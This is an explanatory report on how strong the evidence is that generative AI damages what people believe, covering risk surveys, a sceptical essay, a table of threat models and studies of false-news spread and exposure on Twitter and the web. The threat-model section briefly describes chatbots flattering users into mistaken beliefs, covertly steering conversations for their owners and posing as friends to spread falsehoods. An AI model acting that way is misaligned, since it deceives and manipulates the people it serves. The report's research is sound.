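# How Strong Is the Evidence That AI Harms What People Know and Believe?

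## The claims about AI and false belief, and what each needs to be true

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. It came into wide use after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and warnings soon followed that it would damage what people know and believe. Many of these warnings concern misinformation, which is false or misleading content, whether deliberately deceptive (disinformation) or not. Others concern chatbots that are too persuasive, get facts wrong or flatter their users, and a public that stops trusting genuine evidence. Researchers have tested parts of these warnings and disagree about how much harm AI has done or is likely to do.

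### Who is worried

The World Economic Forum, the foundation behind the annual Davos meeting, surveyed over 1,300 experts for its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026). They ranked misinformation and disinformation fifth among the risks for 2026, second over two years and fourth over ten. The same item had led the short-term ranking in 2024 and 2025, as von Sikorski and Hameleers note in *Disinformation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025). But the item covers false information from any source, so its rank is weak evidence that the experts were worried about AI in particular. A separate item, "adverse outcomes of AI technologies", ranked thirtieth over two years and fifth over ten. The Forum suggests that respondents may see AI's dangers as distant, or as part of other risks such as misinformation.

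Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers a more direct question in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, and 1,345 of them rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. For the spread of false information, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern. That item gave the example of deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that show a real person doing or saying what they did not. For the manipulation of large-scale public opinion trends, 79% chose one of those two ratings. No other scenario scored higher than 73%, including dangerous groups using AI to make engineered viruses.

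The 86% is easy to overinterpret. Only 15% of the researchers contacted took the survey, which ran in autumn 2023, and AI researchers are not necessarily experts on how voters make up their minds. Grace and colleagues also point out that respondents might call a scenario concerning because it is likely or because it would be disastrous, and readers can't tell which from the answers.

The public is worried too. In *Behind the Deepfake* (2024), a UK survey, 90.4% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned about the spread of deepfakes, 92.1% about growing distrust in information, 91.8% about the manipulation of public opinion and 87.4% about effects on election results. About nine in ten were also concerned about fraud and about extremist propaganda, so the answers probably reflect general unease more than a judgement about which harms are likely. An eight-country survey by Ejaz and colleagues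 (2024), cited in Simon and Altay's *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), found 84% concerned about the use of AI to create fake content. In the United States, the Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* describes both the public and AI experts as highly concerned about AI spreading inaccurate information.

Sceptics attribute numbers like these to the third-person effect, psychologists' name for people's tendency to think that the media mislead others more than themselves. Anyone who thinks their neighbours are gullible will fear a tool that makes lying easier. This may well explain some of the worry, but it doesn't show whether the worry is correct.

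Official assessments from 2026 differ. The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly set up, warns of "epistemic erosion", a gradual loss of the shared ability to tell truth from falsehood, and of "synthetic consensus", AI content that simulates broad public agreement where none exists. It also states that deepfakes have heavily influenced some elections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on the risks of general-purpose AI, is more guarded. It finds limited systematic evidence that AI manipulation outside the laboratory is widespread, or effective compared with what humans write. The two differ partly because they apply different standards of evidence. The Panel bases its statement about elections on documented cases, and a case can show that a deepfake circulated without showing that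 it changed a vote. The Panel does not want to wait for better evidence because governments that hold out for proof may get it only after the chance to act has passed.

### The sceptical case

In *Misinformation reloaded*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. They address three fears common in the year after ChatGPT's release: that AI would increase the amount of misinformation, improve its quality, and tailor it to each person.

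One fear is that AI will produce so much false content that the public loses sight of what is true. Skeptics reply that demand limits how much misinformation people consume, so extra supply would matter only if falsehoods were scarce or if many people wanted falsehoods they could not find. They argue that neither is the case. Lies were easy to produce before AI, and many false posts already go unnoticed and so have no effect. People who want a falsehood are also easy to satisfy, since they care more about the broad narrative than the particular story. Those who consume a lot of misinformation are a small, very active group, distinguished by strong partisanship or low trust in institutions rather than by special access. Attention is also limited, so a new false post mostly competes with older ones.

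Better misinformation could mean text that sounds more scientific or images that look more real. Simon, Altay and Mercier answer that Photoshop has long made convincing fakes possible, and that some producers may have reasons not to polish their work, such as wanting to seem authentic. Most people also see so little misinformation that they would hardly notice an improvement in it. Reliable outlets can use AI too, and people read much more reliable content than misinformation. The gain in appeal for misinformation would therefore have to be 20 to 100 times the gain for reliable content to outweigh it. For example, with twenty reliable items for every false one, a 1% gain for reliable content offsets a 20% gain for misinformation. This assumes that a false item does about as much harm as a true item does good, which is doubtful for something like a forged military order.

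The essay's main argument about personalized misinformation is that the cost of reaching people is the bottleneck. AI can write a thousand versions of a message, but somebody still has to put each one in front of the right reader. Before AI, targeted political advertising had shown mostly limited effects, partly because many people ignore it. The language models of 2023 also had no direct information about their users.

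That last premise is weaker than it was, because over a billion people now use conversational AI each week, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and they tell chatbots about themselves as they talk. The bigger problem for the sceptics is that much of their case rests on how hard it is to get misinformation to people, and a popular chatbot already has a large audience. Simon, Altay and Mercier left most of this aside. They called it "entirely speculative" that chatbots might pose as people, form relationships and then feed misinformation to the people they had befriended. They did not examine errors in chatbot answers in detail, though they saw no clear route from such errors to a significant risk for society. They also conceded that their evidence came mostly from wealthy democracies with competitive media. Their essay is strong on content that strangers post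 but much weaker on conversations with chatbots, which is where research has been moving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a shift in attention from broadcasting misleading content towards subtler manipulation, including flattery and emotional exploitation.

Simon and Altay judge that the damage many people predicted for the 2024 elections did not happen. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, warn against treating that year's calm as a sign of stability. Von Sikorski and Hameleers think it is too early to judge either way, and add that unfounded warnings can also do harm by making people doubt accurate news.

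### Eight threat models

A threat model is a specific account of how AI would cause harm, including who does what, to whom, and by what steps. "AI misinformation" is too vague to be a threat model because it combines accounts that need quite different things to be true.

| Threat model | What happens | What has to be true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A flood of false content | People or automated accounts post AI-made falsehoods in great volume | The extra content reaches people who would not otherwise have seen falsehoods, or crowds out true content, and it changes what they believe |
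| Deepfakes | Someone circulates a fake image, recording or video of a real person | Viewers take it for real, or think worse of the person anyway, and a written lie or a crude edit would have done less |
| Targeted messages | A campaign has AI write a different message for each person or group | The fitted message beats the best single message by enough to repay the cost of finding and reaching each reader |
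| Persuasive chatbots used openly by campaigns | A campaign offers voters a chatbot that argues for its side (overt persuasion) | Voters choose to talk to it, change their minds, and stay changed once the other side replies |
| Hidden steering by a chatbot's owner | The owner has the chatbot slip arguments for a position into conversations about other things (stealth persuasion) | The slant moves people who came for something else, and too few of them notice |
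| Errors in chatbot answers | A chatbot gives a false answer to an honest question | Errors are common on questions that matter, users do not check, and their usual sources would have served them better |
| General distrust | People who know that fakes exist begin to doubt genuine evidence | The doubt falls on true content as well as false, and it goes beyond sensible caution |
| Agreement with users' mistaken beliefs | A chatbot agrees with or flatters its user at the expense of accuracy (sycophancy) | Users arrive with a mistake and leave surer of it than they would have been without the chatbot |

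Several entries in the right-hand column contain a comparison, and whether the claim is true often depends on it. For example, a deepfake that fools people is a new danger only if a lie told without AI would have fooled fewer of them.

Deepfakes and general distrust cause nearly opposite harms. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on the conflict in Sudan, distinguishes actual deepfakes, which lead people to believe something false, from the mere suspicion of deepfakes, which leads them to reject something true. A campaign that teaches people to suspect what they see may therefore reduce the first harm and increase the second. General distrust also helps dishonest people dismiss genuine evidence as fake, and researchers call the benefit they gain the liar's dividend. Simon, Altay and Mercier doubt that AI adds much here, since politicians disowned inconvenient recordings before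 it existed, and whether such a denial works probably depends more on partisanship and trust in the person making it than on AI.

The two threat models about persuasion raise the separate question of whether persuasion is a harm at all. A campaign's chatbot could change minds using only true statements and good arguments, and many people would consider that a healthy part of democracy. Experts often distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation, or influencing people without their full awareness or understanding, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they disagree about where the line falls. Almost any definition would count hidden steering as manipulation. To assess harm from open campaigning, a study has to check whether the chatbot's claims were accurate as well as how much people changed their views.

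### From production to behaviour

Most of the threat models depend on the same five steps. Someone or something produces the content. A person sees or hears it. The person's belief changes, and the change lasts, whether for a day or a year. Finally, the person behaves differently, for example by voting another way, refusing a vaccine or sharing the claim. If any step fails, the harm does not occur.

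For the middle three links there is a simple formula:

> average shift = share of people reached × effect on each person reached × share of the effect that lasts

If a message reaches 1 person in 100, moves each of them by 10 points and half of that movement lasts, the population average shifts by 0.05 points. Because these three numbers are multiplied, a large one cannot make up for a tiny one. Much of the disagreement between alarmed and sceptical researchers arises because one side focuses on the effect on each person and the other on the share of people reached.

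The effect in the formula has to be measured on the people the content actually reaches, and if they already agreed with it, there is little left to change. The amount of false content produced is not in the formula, so a tenfold increase changes the average only if it raises one of the three terms. A claim about behaviour needs a further step, since people can change an opinion and still vote as before. An average shift of 0.05 points could mean a slight influence on everybody or a severe delusion in a few people, and when AI agrees with users' mistaken beliefs, those few may be what matters. For general distrust, reach has to be defined more broadly, because a warning about deepfakes can make people distrustful even if they never see one.

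### Which studies measure which link

Opinion surveys like the ones above measure none of these links. They record what people fear.

Studies that track posts show what people publish and repost, but give little information about how many people saw it. Exposure studies use records of what people saw or visited. Case records, such as investigations of influence campaigns, show what somebody tried and sometimes how far it spread, but seldom how it affected anyone's beliefs. In an audit, researchers ask a chatbot questions and check the answers to measure how often it makes errors. Usage records are then needed to show how often real people ask such questions.

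Researchers need an experiment to learn whether content changes belief. People who read false news may differ from people who do not in age, party or prior beliefs, so simply comparing the two groups proves little. In an experiment, researchers randomly assign some participants to get the message and others to get a different message or none. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so a later difference between them comes from the message or from chance.

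In a survey experiment, recruited participants read a text or talk to a chatbot and then report their views. This isolates the effect on each person reached, and asking again weeks later shows how much of the effect lasts. It can't show what share of people would be reached in ordinary life, because the researchers arrange for everyone to receive the treatment. A field experiment assigns the treatment at random in ordinary life, where people may scroll past the message or never see it, so its result includes the difficulty of reaching them. Some field experiments also record behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists reasons to expect smaller effects outside the laboratory: getting content in front of people often costs more than making it, being wrong has real consequences, and people may hear competing views.

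Studies report results mainly in two units, percentage points and standard deviations (SDs). A percentage point can mean either one unit on a 0 to 100 scale or one person in a hundred. Average agreement can rise from 50 to 53 without anyone changing sides, whereas a rise in a candidate's support from 50% to 53% means that, on balance, three people in a hundred moved to that candidate. That rise in support can also be reported as 6 *percent*, which sounds bigger. An SD measures how widely answers vary. If answers on a 0 to 100 scale have an SD of 25 points, an effect of 0.1 SD is 2.5 points. Researchers use SDs to compare studies that asked their questions on different scales.

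Chance makes every estimate somewhat uncertain. Studies usually report this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that, if the study were repeated many times, 95% of the ranges would contain the true effect. When the range includes zero, the results are consistent with the message having no effect, and if the range is also wide, they are consistent with a large effect too.

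## Tracking posts: does false news spread faster than true news?

The best-known evidence that false news spreads faster than true news online comes from Twitter, now called X. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, tracked true and false claims on the platform from its launch in 2006 until 2017. Generative AI was not yet in wide use, so the data can't be used to measure its effects. They are still relevant to the worry that AI will flood the internet with false claims, because such a flood would be more serious if false claims already spread faster than true ones, whoever writes them.

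### Following retweets back to their source

Vosoughi and colleagues used verdicts from six fact-checking websites, including Snopes and PolitiFact, to label Twitter posts as true, false or mixed. The sites agreed with one another 95 to 98% of the time. To find the posts, the researchers collected English-language replies that linked to a fact-check from one of these sites, traced each reply to the post it answered, and gathered all the retweets of that post.

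This produced about 126,000 cascades. A cascade is one original post and the unbroken chain of retweets that follows from it. If ten people independently post a claim and nobody retweets it, the claim has ten cascades of one person each. About 3 million people took part in the cascades, posting or retweeting more than 4.5 million times.

The researchers recorded each cascade's size (how many users took part), depth (how many retweet steps it went from the original post), breadth (the most users at any one step) and speed. False news scored higher than true news on all four measures. The top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true ones rarely reached more than 1,000. True news took about six times as long as false news to reach 1,500 people and twenty times as long to get ten steps deep. False political news spread further than false news on any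 other subject.

"Reach" here counts only the people who posted or retweeted a claim, not everyone who saw it. The counts also don't show whether those people believed it, or whether a small minority of users did most of the sharing.

The users who spread false stories had fewer followers, tweeted less and had joined Twitter more recently than those who spread true ones, so bigger accounts do not explain why false stories spread faster. When Vosoughi and colleagues used a statistical model to hold such characteristics of the original poster constant, falsehoods were still 70% more likely to be retweeted than true stories.

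Vosoughi and colleagues' explanation is that false news is more novel. They sampled the tweets that about 5,000 users had been exposed to in the 60 days before retweeting a rumour. Software sorted the tweets into 200 topics, and the researchers used these to calculate how far each rumour differed from what the user had recently seen. False rumours differed more than true ones. Replies to false rumours also contained more words expressing surprise and disgust, while replies to true ones contained more words expressing sadness, anticipation, joy and trust. These findings fit the novelty explanation but do not prove it, because a false story can be shocking or funny as well as new, and any of these qualities might make people share it. The researchers themselves do not claim that novelty causes retweets.

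Automated accounts, or bots, did not explain the gap. The researchers used detection software to remove bots before the main analysis. When they put the bots back, true and false news both spread faster by roughly the same amount, and false news still spread faster than true news. The same was true when they dropped every cascade started by a bot. They concluded that humans are responsible for the difference. This is good evidence about the bots of 2006 to 2017, or at least those the software could detect, but we can infer little from it about accounts run by language models, which can write original posts and hold conversations.

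### What the sample represents

A claim entered the data only if a fact-checker had investigated it and somebody had posted a link to the fact-check in a reply. Pröllochs, Bär and Feuerriegel (2021), in *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors*, used the same data and counted 82,605 false cascades, 24,409 true ones and 19,287 without a clear verdict, from 2,448 rumours. Fact-checkers spend their time on claims that look doubtful, so the roughly three-to-one ratio of false to true cascades can't be assumed to hold for Twitter as a whole.

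The true cascades are therefore about claims that turned out to be true but seemed questionable enough for someone to check. An ordinary report of an election result or a storm warning would seldom qualify. The study compares false rumours with true rumours, but people often cite it as if it had compared false rumours with the news. Researchers who sample by news source get different results. According to *Topology comparison of Twitter diffusion networks effectively reveals misleading information* (2020), misleading articles spread deeper than mainstream news but had a smaller total audience.

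Counting by cascade also affects the comparison. In the data of Vosoughi and colleagues, a greater share of true rumours than of false ones had more than 1,000 separate cascades. A true story that thousands of people post independently could involve more people in total than a false story that spreads in one long chain. An earlier Facebook study by Friggeri and colleagues, covering about 4,000 rumours, found that true rumours were shared more often than false ones and differed little in depth. Vosoughi and colleagues discount it because it was smaller, ended before false news rose after 2013, and counted shares, which don't necessarily mean deeper or faster spread. The last point is fair, but total shares matter at least as much as depth when judging total harm.

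A more serious objection is that the result may come from how fact-checkers choose claims. If they pick false claims because those are already going viral, and true claims for other reasons, false cascades will look larger even if falsehood has no advantage. Vosoughi and colleagues tested this with a second sample. They ran rumour-detection software on 3 million English-language tweets from 2016 and had three students independently research the rumours it found, excluding any that the fact-checking sites had covered. The students agreed on 90% of 13,240 cascades. Among those, false rumours again spread further, faster, deeper and more broadly, with results nearly identical to those from the main data.

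The second sample is a strong answer to the charge because no fact-checker chose its claims. But it doesn't widen the comparison, because it still consists of rumours, chosen by software, and comes from a single year with a US presidential election.

### Cascades of equal size

A large cascade is usually deeper and broader than a small one because it has more people in it. *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (Juul and Ugander, 2021) therefore compared true and false cascades of the same size in the same Twitter data to test whether false news spreads in a different pattern from true news or just produces bigger cascades.

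Suppose, for example, that there are ten true cascades and ten false ones. Nine of the true cascades are small, involving 10 people and going two steps deep, and one is large, involving 1,000 people and going eight steps deep. Of the false cascades, five are small and five are large, with the same sizes and depths. The false cascades are about twice as deep on average (5 steps versus 2.6), but only because half of them grew large, compared with one in ten of the true ones. Among cascades of the same size, true and false ones go equally deep.

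In the real data, Juul and Ugander found that the larger size of false cascades could "almost entirely" explain the reported differences in structure between true and false cascades. When they compared videos, pictures, news and petitions in the same way, differences in structure persisted, so the method doesn't remove every difference.

The reanalysis overturns the idea that falsehood takes a peculiar route through the network. It leaves standing the finding that false cascades were larger, which Juul and Ugander put down to greater infectiousness, meaning that each person is likelier to pass the story on. A small advantage of this kind can have large effects. In a textbook model of spreading, if each share leads on average to *m* further shares, and *m* is below 1, then

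> average cascade size = 1 ÷ (1 − *m*)

When *m* is 0.5, the average cascade has 2 people. When *m* is 70% higher, at 0.85, the average is nearly 7. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show how a moderate difference in people's willingness to share can produce much bigger cascades, even if the stories travel in the same way.

In Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?*, Ugander argues that a platform gains little by restraining accounts with huge followings or flagging stories that have passed through long chains of shares, because either step would slow true and false news alike. Ugander prefers measures that lower infectiousness, such as prompting people to think about accuracy before they share.

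Juul and Ugander list speed among the properties that researchers compare, but their main result is about structure, meaning who passed the story to whom rather than when. Stanford Engineering describes their work as going against the belief that fake news spreads faster and reports that cascades of equal size did not differ in their spreading patterns, but it gives no times. The reanalysis therefore gives reason to doubt the claim that false news spreads faster, but does not clearly refute it.

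The "six times" figure has a related weakness. According to Science News, no true story in the data spread to more than about 1,600 people. Science News Explores' *On Twitter, fake news has greater allure than truth does* puts the largest false cascade at almost 47,000. A true cascade that reached 1,500 people was therefore nearly finished, and cascades tend to slow down as they run out of new sharers. A false cascade on its way to 20,000 would pass 1,500 while still growing quickly. Some of the sixfold gap may therefore also be an effect of size. Because so few true cascades reached 1,500 people, the figure describes extreme cases rather than typical true and false stories.

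### When volunteers choose the posts

Sampling can reverse the result. In January 2021 Twitter launched Birdwatch, a pilot that let volunteers mark any tweet as misleading or not misleading and write a note explaining why. Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2022), in *Diffusion of Community Fact-Checked Misinformation on Twitter*, studied 15,256 tweets that volunteers had checked by the end of February 2022. Tweets marked misleading averaged 1,478 retweets, and those marked not misleading averaged 2,478. After adjusting for the tweet author's follower count, account age, verified status and similar factors, the researchers estimated that misleading tweets received 36.62% fewer retweets. Very few Twitter users could see the notes during the pilot, so the notes probably didn't cause the difference.

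The volunteers picked very different posts from the ones in the 2018 study. The accounts that posted them had about forty times as many followers on average, and 49% were verified, compared with 2% in the earlier study. The comparison group is also small and unusual. Only 872 of the 15,256 tweets were labeled "not misleading", and volunteers are most likely to defend a tweet when it is prominent and disputed. The labels are also less reliable. The main analysis used the first note written about each tweet, and when seven outside raters reviewed 300 of the notes, their typical rating was agreement in 73% of cases. Drolsbach and Pröllochs do not claim that their sample represents misinformation better than the fact-checkers' sample does. Their result shows that false news does not always spread further on social media, and that the answer depends heavily on who selects the posts.

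Professional fact-checkers leave many rumours unchecked. In *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024) looked for fact-checks of 135 false, misleading or unsupported rumours from the 2022 US midterm elections. Researchers had logged these rumours as they appeared, whether or not anyone had checked them. Only 63 (47%) had a fact-check. The share for all election rumours is probably lower, because the list left out rumours with very little spread.

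The median fact-checked rumour had 9,613 posts, against 1,687 for the median unchecked one, so a researcher who relies on fact-checks to find falsehoods will tend to overestimate how far the average falsehood spreads. Fact-checkers also covered some types of claim more than others. They checked all nine rumours about statistically improbable results but only 6 of the 32 about people being prevented from voting.

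The gap between true and false rumours may still be real. If fact-checkers favour popular claims of both kinds, the bias could raise both averages and leave the gap much the same. Wack and colleagues couldn't test this because they had no true rumours to compare, so the students' sample from 2016 remains the best evidence that the gap is real. Together, the studies support the conclusion that false rumours on Twitter before 2018 tended to produce larger cascades than true ones, but not the broader claim that false posts in general outperform true ones.

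### The part played by ranking algorithms

Retweets are only one way a post reaches readers. X also chooses posts for each user's "For You" feed, and in March 2023 it published much of the code that does this. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, used that code to simulate the ranking system, without altering any real person's feed.

X's software predicts how likely a user is to reply to a post, retweet it, like it and so on, then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. In the 2023 code the main part of the score was

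> score = 13.5 × chance of a reply + 1 × chance of a retweet + 0.5 × chance of a like + …

Because the terms are added, a post that few people would reply to can still score well if many would like or retweet it. Li and Gao suspected that this helps unreliable sources, reasoning that a reply takes thought while a like or retweet takes one click. Records from the 2024 US election partly fit this idea. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies were 33.0% of all replies, retweets and quotes for tweets linking to low-credibility websites, and 46.4% for tweets linking to reputable news outlets.

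They then changed the scoring rule in the simulation so that a post got its full score only if the software predicted enough replies and quotes. This cut the share of exposure going to low-credibility tweets by up to about 8% of its original level. When they kept the score as a weighted sum and changed only the weights, 74.3% of the 2,083 combinations they tried widened the advantage of low-credibility tweets. The 8% is a rough guide to what might happen on a real platform, because the simulation allots exposure in proportion to a post's score and uses a ranking model trained on far less data than X's own.

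The paper's title overstates its findings. On X itself, the average low-credibility tweet received only about a third as many impressions (times X displayed it) as the average tweet linking to a reputable outlet. The simulated advantage for unreliable sources is relative to an alternative scoring rule, not to reliable sources. The labels also describe websites rather than claims. When Li and Gao tested individual tweets, 400 rated by a language model and 805 that volunteers had marked as misleading, the alternative rule did not push misleading tweets down more than others. The ranking formula may well help sites with poor records, but there's no sign here that it favours false claims as such.

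### Misleading posts made with AI

None of the studies discussed so far separates AI-generated content from the rest. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) does so for 82,076 misleading posts that appeared on X between January 2023 and January 2025. It uses Community Notes, the successor to Birdwatch, in which volunteers write notes on posts and rate one another's notes. X shows a note to everyone only if people with differing perspectives rate it helpful. The researchers collected posts with notes shown to everyone and used Gemma 3, a Google language model, to check whether each note mentioned that the content was AI-generated. If it did, they counted the post as AI-generated.

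This method identified 6,024 posts, or 7.33%, as containing AI-generated content. After adjusting for topic, type of media, the author's following and other factors, the researchers found that these posts received 15.91% more reposts, 19.25% more likes and 12.28% more impressions than the other misleading posts. These differences are modest. For comparison, misleading posts with a video received 45.86% more reposts than those with no image or video. About 19% of the AI posts were about entertainment, nearly twice the share among the other posts, while a smaller share were about politics and a much smaller share about health.

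They looked less dangerous in other ways too. Gemma 3, an AI model, rated 77% of them low in believability, against 62% of the other misleading posts, and 38% low in potential for harm, against 28%. High ratings were equally rare in both groups, at around 5 or 6%. These are the model's ratings, not those of X users, and the researchers had told it that every post was misleading, which may have lowered its believability scores. Three human coders checked the model's work and mostly agreed with it. But for believability and harm, they judged pairs in which the model had rated one post low and the other high, which are the easiest cases to tell apart.

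If the ratings are roughly right, the extra reposts are weak evidence of deception. People may be sharing an absurd AI picture because it is funny. Across all the posts in the data, more believable ones got fewer likes and impressions. Earlier evidence suggests that fake pictures were already popular before the current AI tools. In the Birdwatch data from 2021 and early 2022, misleading posts got fewer retweets overall, but manipulated media and satire got more. Drolsbach and colleagues found that AI posts were still reposted more after they accounted for notes that flagged manipulated images or video, so AI may increase sharing beyond the effect of ordinary fakery.

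The 7.33% is a share of the misleading posts that received a helpful note. Those posts were unusually widely seen, with more than 168 billion impressions in total, or about two million each. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much of the content on X is AI-generated, or even how much of the misinformation there is.

The method also misses AI content that nobody recognised. Volunteers can often spot an AI picture by its flaws, but a false paragraph written by a chatbot looks much like one written by a person. A note on that paragraph would correct the facts but probably not mention AI, so the post would count as ordinary misinformation. Consistent with this, 87% of the AI posts in the data contained an image, video or animation, compared with 70% of the others. Convincing deepfakes are also less likely than clumsy ones to attract a note that identifies them. Both omissions make the true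 share of AI content higher than 7.33%, and the missing deepfakes may partly explain why the AI posts that volunteers caught seemed so unbelievable.

The notes also complicate the comparison of reposts. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) found that a displayed note sizably reduces engagement with a post, and that the effect depends on when the note appears. Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, found no evidence that introducing the feature lowered engagement with misleading posts overall, probably because notes tend to appear after the period of fastest spread. If volunteers take longer to agree on a suspicious video than on a wrong statistic, AI posts would go longer without a note, and some of their 15.91% lead would come from that delay.

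## Measuring exposure: how many people see false content?

Retweet counts leave out people who read a post without sharing it, so researchers need other records to measure exposure. The best-known American studies of exposure cover 2016 to 2020, before generative AI was widely used. They show how large the audience for false content was when people had to write it themselves, which makes them a useful baseline for assessing fears that AI will produce a flood of it.

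### How researchers measure exposure

In a browser panel, volunteers install software that logs the websites they visit, and researchers check the log against a list of sites known for publishing false stories. This is more accurate than asking people what they remember reading. The main weakness is that scrolling doesn't change a page's address. Someone can read false headlines on Facebook for an hour, and the log will show only facebook.com unless they click a link. Browser software also misses activity in apps. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* draws on panels that logged app use as well, but a record that somebody opened Twitter doesn't show what they read there.

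In another method, researchers match names in voter registration records to Twitter accounts, which gives them a sample of real people. They then collect posts from the accounts those people follow. This captures posts that nobody clicked on, but it measures only potential exposure, since a user who follows 500 accounts will never scroll through everything those accounts post.

Platforms have data on what they showed to whom, but they rarely publish it. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, complain that companies are increasingly limiting researchers' access to data. *Misinformed about misinformation* describes the same trend, particularly in the Global South.

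Most of these studies also label whole websites rather than individual stories, because nobody can check millions of articles. Budak and colleagues point out that this method counts a true article on an unreliable site as exposure to misinformation and misses a false article in a respected newspaper.

### Websites, feeds and television

Moore, Dahlke and Hancock (2023), in *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2020 US election*, repeated a browser-panel study that Guess, Nyhan and Reifler had done for the 2016 election. Both studies used panels from the polling firm YouGov and covered the four weeks before election day and the week after. The share of American adults who visited at least one untrustworthy website fell from 44.3% in 2016 to 26.2% (95% confidence interval 22.5% to 29.8%) in 2020, even though the 2020 study used a list of 1,796 such sites and the 2016 study a list of 490.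 Visitors to these sites also made fewer visits on average (22.8, down from 32.1) and spent less time on each (about 39 seconds, down from 64).

The drop was smaller among the tenth of people with the most conservative news diets. In 2016, 85.2% of them had visited an untrustworthy site, and that share did not fall significantly by 2020. People over 65 visited such sites less in 2020 than in 2016, but were still about twice as likely to do so as people under 30.

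The browser data are solid evidence that visits to untrustworthy websites fell between 2016 and 2020, but rather weak evidence that people saw less misinformation overall. Visits to ordinary news sites held steady, so a general loss of interest in online news doesn't explain the decline. Facebook was the source of 15.1% of visits to untrustworthy sites in 2016, but only 5.6% in 2020. Facebook may have been showing fewer bad links, or people may have been reading headlines there without clicking or moved to apps such as WhatsApp and TikTok. We can't tell which from browser logs. The data also stop a week after election day, so they miss much of the period when false claims of a stolen election were circulating.

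In *Fake News on Twitter During the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election*, Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019) matched voter records to Twitter accounts and studied 16,442 accounts that were active between August and early December 2016. Fake news made up nearly 6% of the news in these users' feeds, but 1% of the users received 80% of the fake news.

When exposure is this concentrated, the average is misleading because nearly everyone is far below it. If 1% of users get 80% of the exposures, the other 99% share the remaining 20%, so the average heavy user gets about 400 times as many as the average user in the rest of the group.

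*Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem* (Allen, Howland and colleagues, 2020) used nationally representative data on Americans' television, desktop and mobile use to estimate that fake news made up about 0.15% of their daily media diet. This is much lower than 6%, mostly because the denominator includes media other than news. News of any kind was at most 14.2% of the media diet, so fake news was roughly 1% of news. Most news consumption was on television, which the website and Twitter studies leave out.

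The 0.15% figure is a good measure of how much of people's attention false news websites take up, but not of how often people hear something false. Allen and colleagues counted fake news by source, so the figure doesn't include a false claim that a politician makes on an ordinary news programme.

### Sharing is not viewing

Bovet and Makse (2019), in *Influence of fake news in Twitter during the 2016 US presidential election*, got a much higher number from the same platform and election. They found that 25% of 30.7 million tweets with links to news outlets led to fake or extremely biased sites. The number is higher partly because it includes partisan outlets such as Breitbart, which accounted for 15% of the tweets. Only 10% led to sites that the researchers classed as fake news or conspiracy theory. The number also counts tweets sent rather than tweets seen, and the people who linked to these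 sites were unusually active, making up only 12% of users.

Facebook data can have a similar bias. Budak and colleagues cite a study in which fake news websites received 7.0% of clicks on links that people had publicly shared at least 100 times, compared with 2.5% of clicks in representative data. A researcher who had only the widely shared links would overestimate these websites' share of clicks nearly threefold.

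Most people share no fake news. Guess, Nagler and Tucker (2019), in *Less than you think*, asked 3,500 survey respondents for access to their Facebook profiles and linked 1,191 profiles to survey answers. Over the 2016 campaign, 101 of these people (8.5%) shared a link to a fake news site, 63 of them only once. After adjusting for ideology, education and other factors, the researchers found that people over 65 shared nearly seven times as many such links as the youngest group. About half the Facebook users in the survey refused access, and those who agreed were somewhat more politically engaged. The researchers could not see anyone's news feed, so older users may have shared more because they saw more.

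*Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024) studied a panel of 664,391 registered voters during the 2020 election. It found that 2,107 of these voters, about 0.3%, shared 80% of the fake news. These supersharers were disproportionately women, older people and Republicans, and they seem to have shared it manually, through persistent retweeting. They reached 5.2% of registered voters on the platform, about sixteen times their own number.

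Concentrated sharing of false content does not imply concentrated viewing, or the reverse. If a celebrity with ten million followers posts a false story that nobody else shares, a very large number of people may still see it. If a thousand conspiracy theorists post only to each other, more people share the content but hardly anyone outside the group sees it. Grinberg and colleagues measured both for Twitter in 2016 and found that viewing was very concentrated, though less so than sharing, with 1% of users receiving 80% of the exposures and 0.1% doing 80% of the sharing.

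### The case that exposure is low

Budak and colleagues argue from findings like these that most people see little false or extremist content, and that a small group with strong motives to seek it out sees most of it. They say people get this wrong in public debate by quoting large numbers without the totals needed to put them in proportion.

Their best example is the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran an online influence campaign before the 2016 election. Facebook said its posts had reached as many as 126 million Americans. Far fewer people quoted the estimate that those posts were 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds. According to *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, the 126 million were users who could have seen the content at some point over two years. On Twitter, 1% of users had 70% of the exposures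 to the Russian accounts. Americans estimate that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation, about ten times what most of these studies suggest.

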